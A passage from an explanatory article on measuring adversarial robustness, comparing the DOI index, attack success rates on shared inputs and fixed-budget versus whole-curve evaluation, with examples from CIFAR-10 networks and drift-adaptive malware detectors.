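| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5.00 | 7.67 |
| DOI | 74% | 65% | 100% |

Adding a third defence could move the frontier and lower the first two defences' scores, but it could not change their order. All the scores have the same denominator, so the ranking depends only on average distances.

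The index needs no reference ε, but it can hide large differences at a particular one. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks tested under the ℓ2 norm illustrate this:

| Trained against | AutoAttack accuracy at 0.5 | Rank of 20 | DOI | Rank of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 changes | 62.2% | 14th | 73.9% | 3rd |
| ℓ∞ changes | 71.1% | 4th | 59.5% | 8th |

The second network scores nine points higher at the customary budget, but the first has a much higher DOI, so the first must do much better at other budgets. Someone who expects changes of about 0.5 would therefore choose the wrong network by relying on DOI. The same thing happens on a smaller scale under ℓ∞, where the network with the highest DOI scored 66.5% at 8/255 and the next two both scored 67.8%.

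Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. Suppose an established defence has been tested with the full 12,000 passes and a new one with only 4,000. If the new defence's curve is already lower at every ε, testers can reject it without further testing, because more passes can only lower its curve, and it would still rank below the established defence after the full test. This does not prove that the new defence is less robust, because the established defence's curve is only an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it more. A certified curve for the established defence would provide the missing lower bound.

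### Attacking the same inputs

ASR usually excludes inputs that a model gets wrong before the attack, so each model has its own set of attacked inputs. One apparent remedy is to attack only the inputs that every model gets right. Suppose network C labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, network D labels 700 correctly, and both are right on 650. An attack fools C on 130 of the 650 shared images and 200 of the 250 that only C gets right. It fools D on 195 of the shared images and 10 of the 50 that only D gets right.

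| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 650 shared images | 20% | 30% |
| ASR on each network's own correct images | 37% | 29% |
| Accuracy under attack on all 1,000 images | 57% | 49.5% |

The first row compares the networks on equal terms, but it leaves out both C's advantage in clean accuracy and the images on which C is weakest.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows how many samples a shared set can exclude. The researchers tested nine versions of a detector that turns each program file into an image and classifies the image. They set the detection thresholds so that 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files would cause a false alarm. Each version then detected different malware, so they attacked only the samples that all nine detected. This left between 54 and 541 samples, depending on the month and the threshold. The month that left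 only 54 had 1,337 malware samples in the data.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this set contains only the malware that the detectors recognise most confidently. Samples just above a detector's threshold are probably the easiest to push below it, but they are excluded from every version's test if one weak version misses them. The ASRs on the shared set are therefore likely to be too low for the versions that detect more. They also depend on which versions are included, because removing the weakest would enlarge the set and could change every other version's ASR. This means the ASRs aren't comparable with those from another study.

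An attack can have a low ASR against a classifier that misses most malware. The most aggressively trained version had the lowest ASR under MalGuise, an attack that modifies the program itself, at 3.2%, but it detected only 31.3% of unmodified malware on average. Another version had an ASR of 5.1% and detected 70.0%. Even if the attack evaded detection for half of the malware the second version normally catches, that version would still catch 35%, more than the first catches with no attack. Li and colleagues report clean detection alongside the ASR, and they recommend the second version.

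For image classifiers, measuring accuracy under attack over the whole test set avoids the problem, because every model is scored on the same inputs. ASR on shared inputs can still be useful alongside it, for example to check whether a defence makes a given image harder to attack or only changes which images the model gets right.

### One budget or a whole curve

A single ε is worth keeping for many purposes because one number is easy to read and rank. Setting the budget in advance gives developers a common target and prevents them from choosing the ε that makes their own defence look best. It also makes their claims testable, since critics know exactly which changes to an input are allowed. RobustBench sets the norm, ε, the standard attack and the test images for each ranking, so two entries in the same ranking are far easier to compare than figures from two separate papers. If the customary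 budget is also the most that an attacker could use in a given application, the rest of the curve is irrelevant.

Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary values of the attack budget ε. They also warn that testing at a fixed ε encourages methods that work only up to that value. Training could push the class boundary just beyond ε, which would give a good score at ε and a steep fall afterwards. Two of the curves they measured, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, change slope near the ε used in training, which they say could be a sign of overfitting. In a clearer case from the malware study, one detector trained against changes of 2/255 had an attack success rate of 3.2% at that budget and 75.9% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 reduced the second figure to 12.1%, but it also cut the detection of unmodified malware from 66.6% to 57.5%. The better choice depends on the changes an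 attacker can make, but the first detector would have looked better in a test at 2/255 alone.

A curve would reveal this difference, but it does not correct for a weak attack. If gradient masking keeps the attack from finding adversarial examples, the curve will be too high at every ε where those examples exist, and its smooth shape may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Extending the curve to very large budgets helps a little, because it also serves as the unlimited-ε check on the attack.

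However, large budgets are a poor basis for an average. On CIFAR-10, the upper end of an ℓ∞ curve may include changes that would make an image unrecognisable to a person, yet robustness there adds as much to the area under the curve as robustness at 2/255. An evaluator who knows the largest change an attacker can make should compare the curves only up to that point. If the attacker is limited to 4/255, B's lead over A at 8/255 doesn't matter. If the limit is 8/255, A's lead at 4/255 matters only if the attacker has some reason to use less than the full budget.
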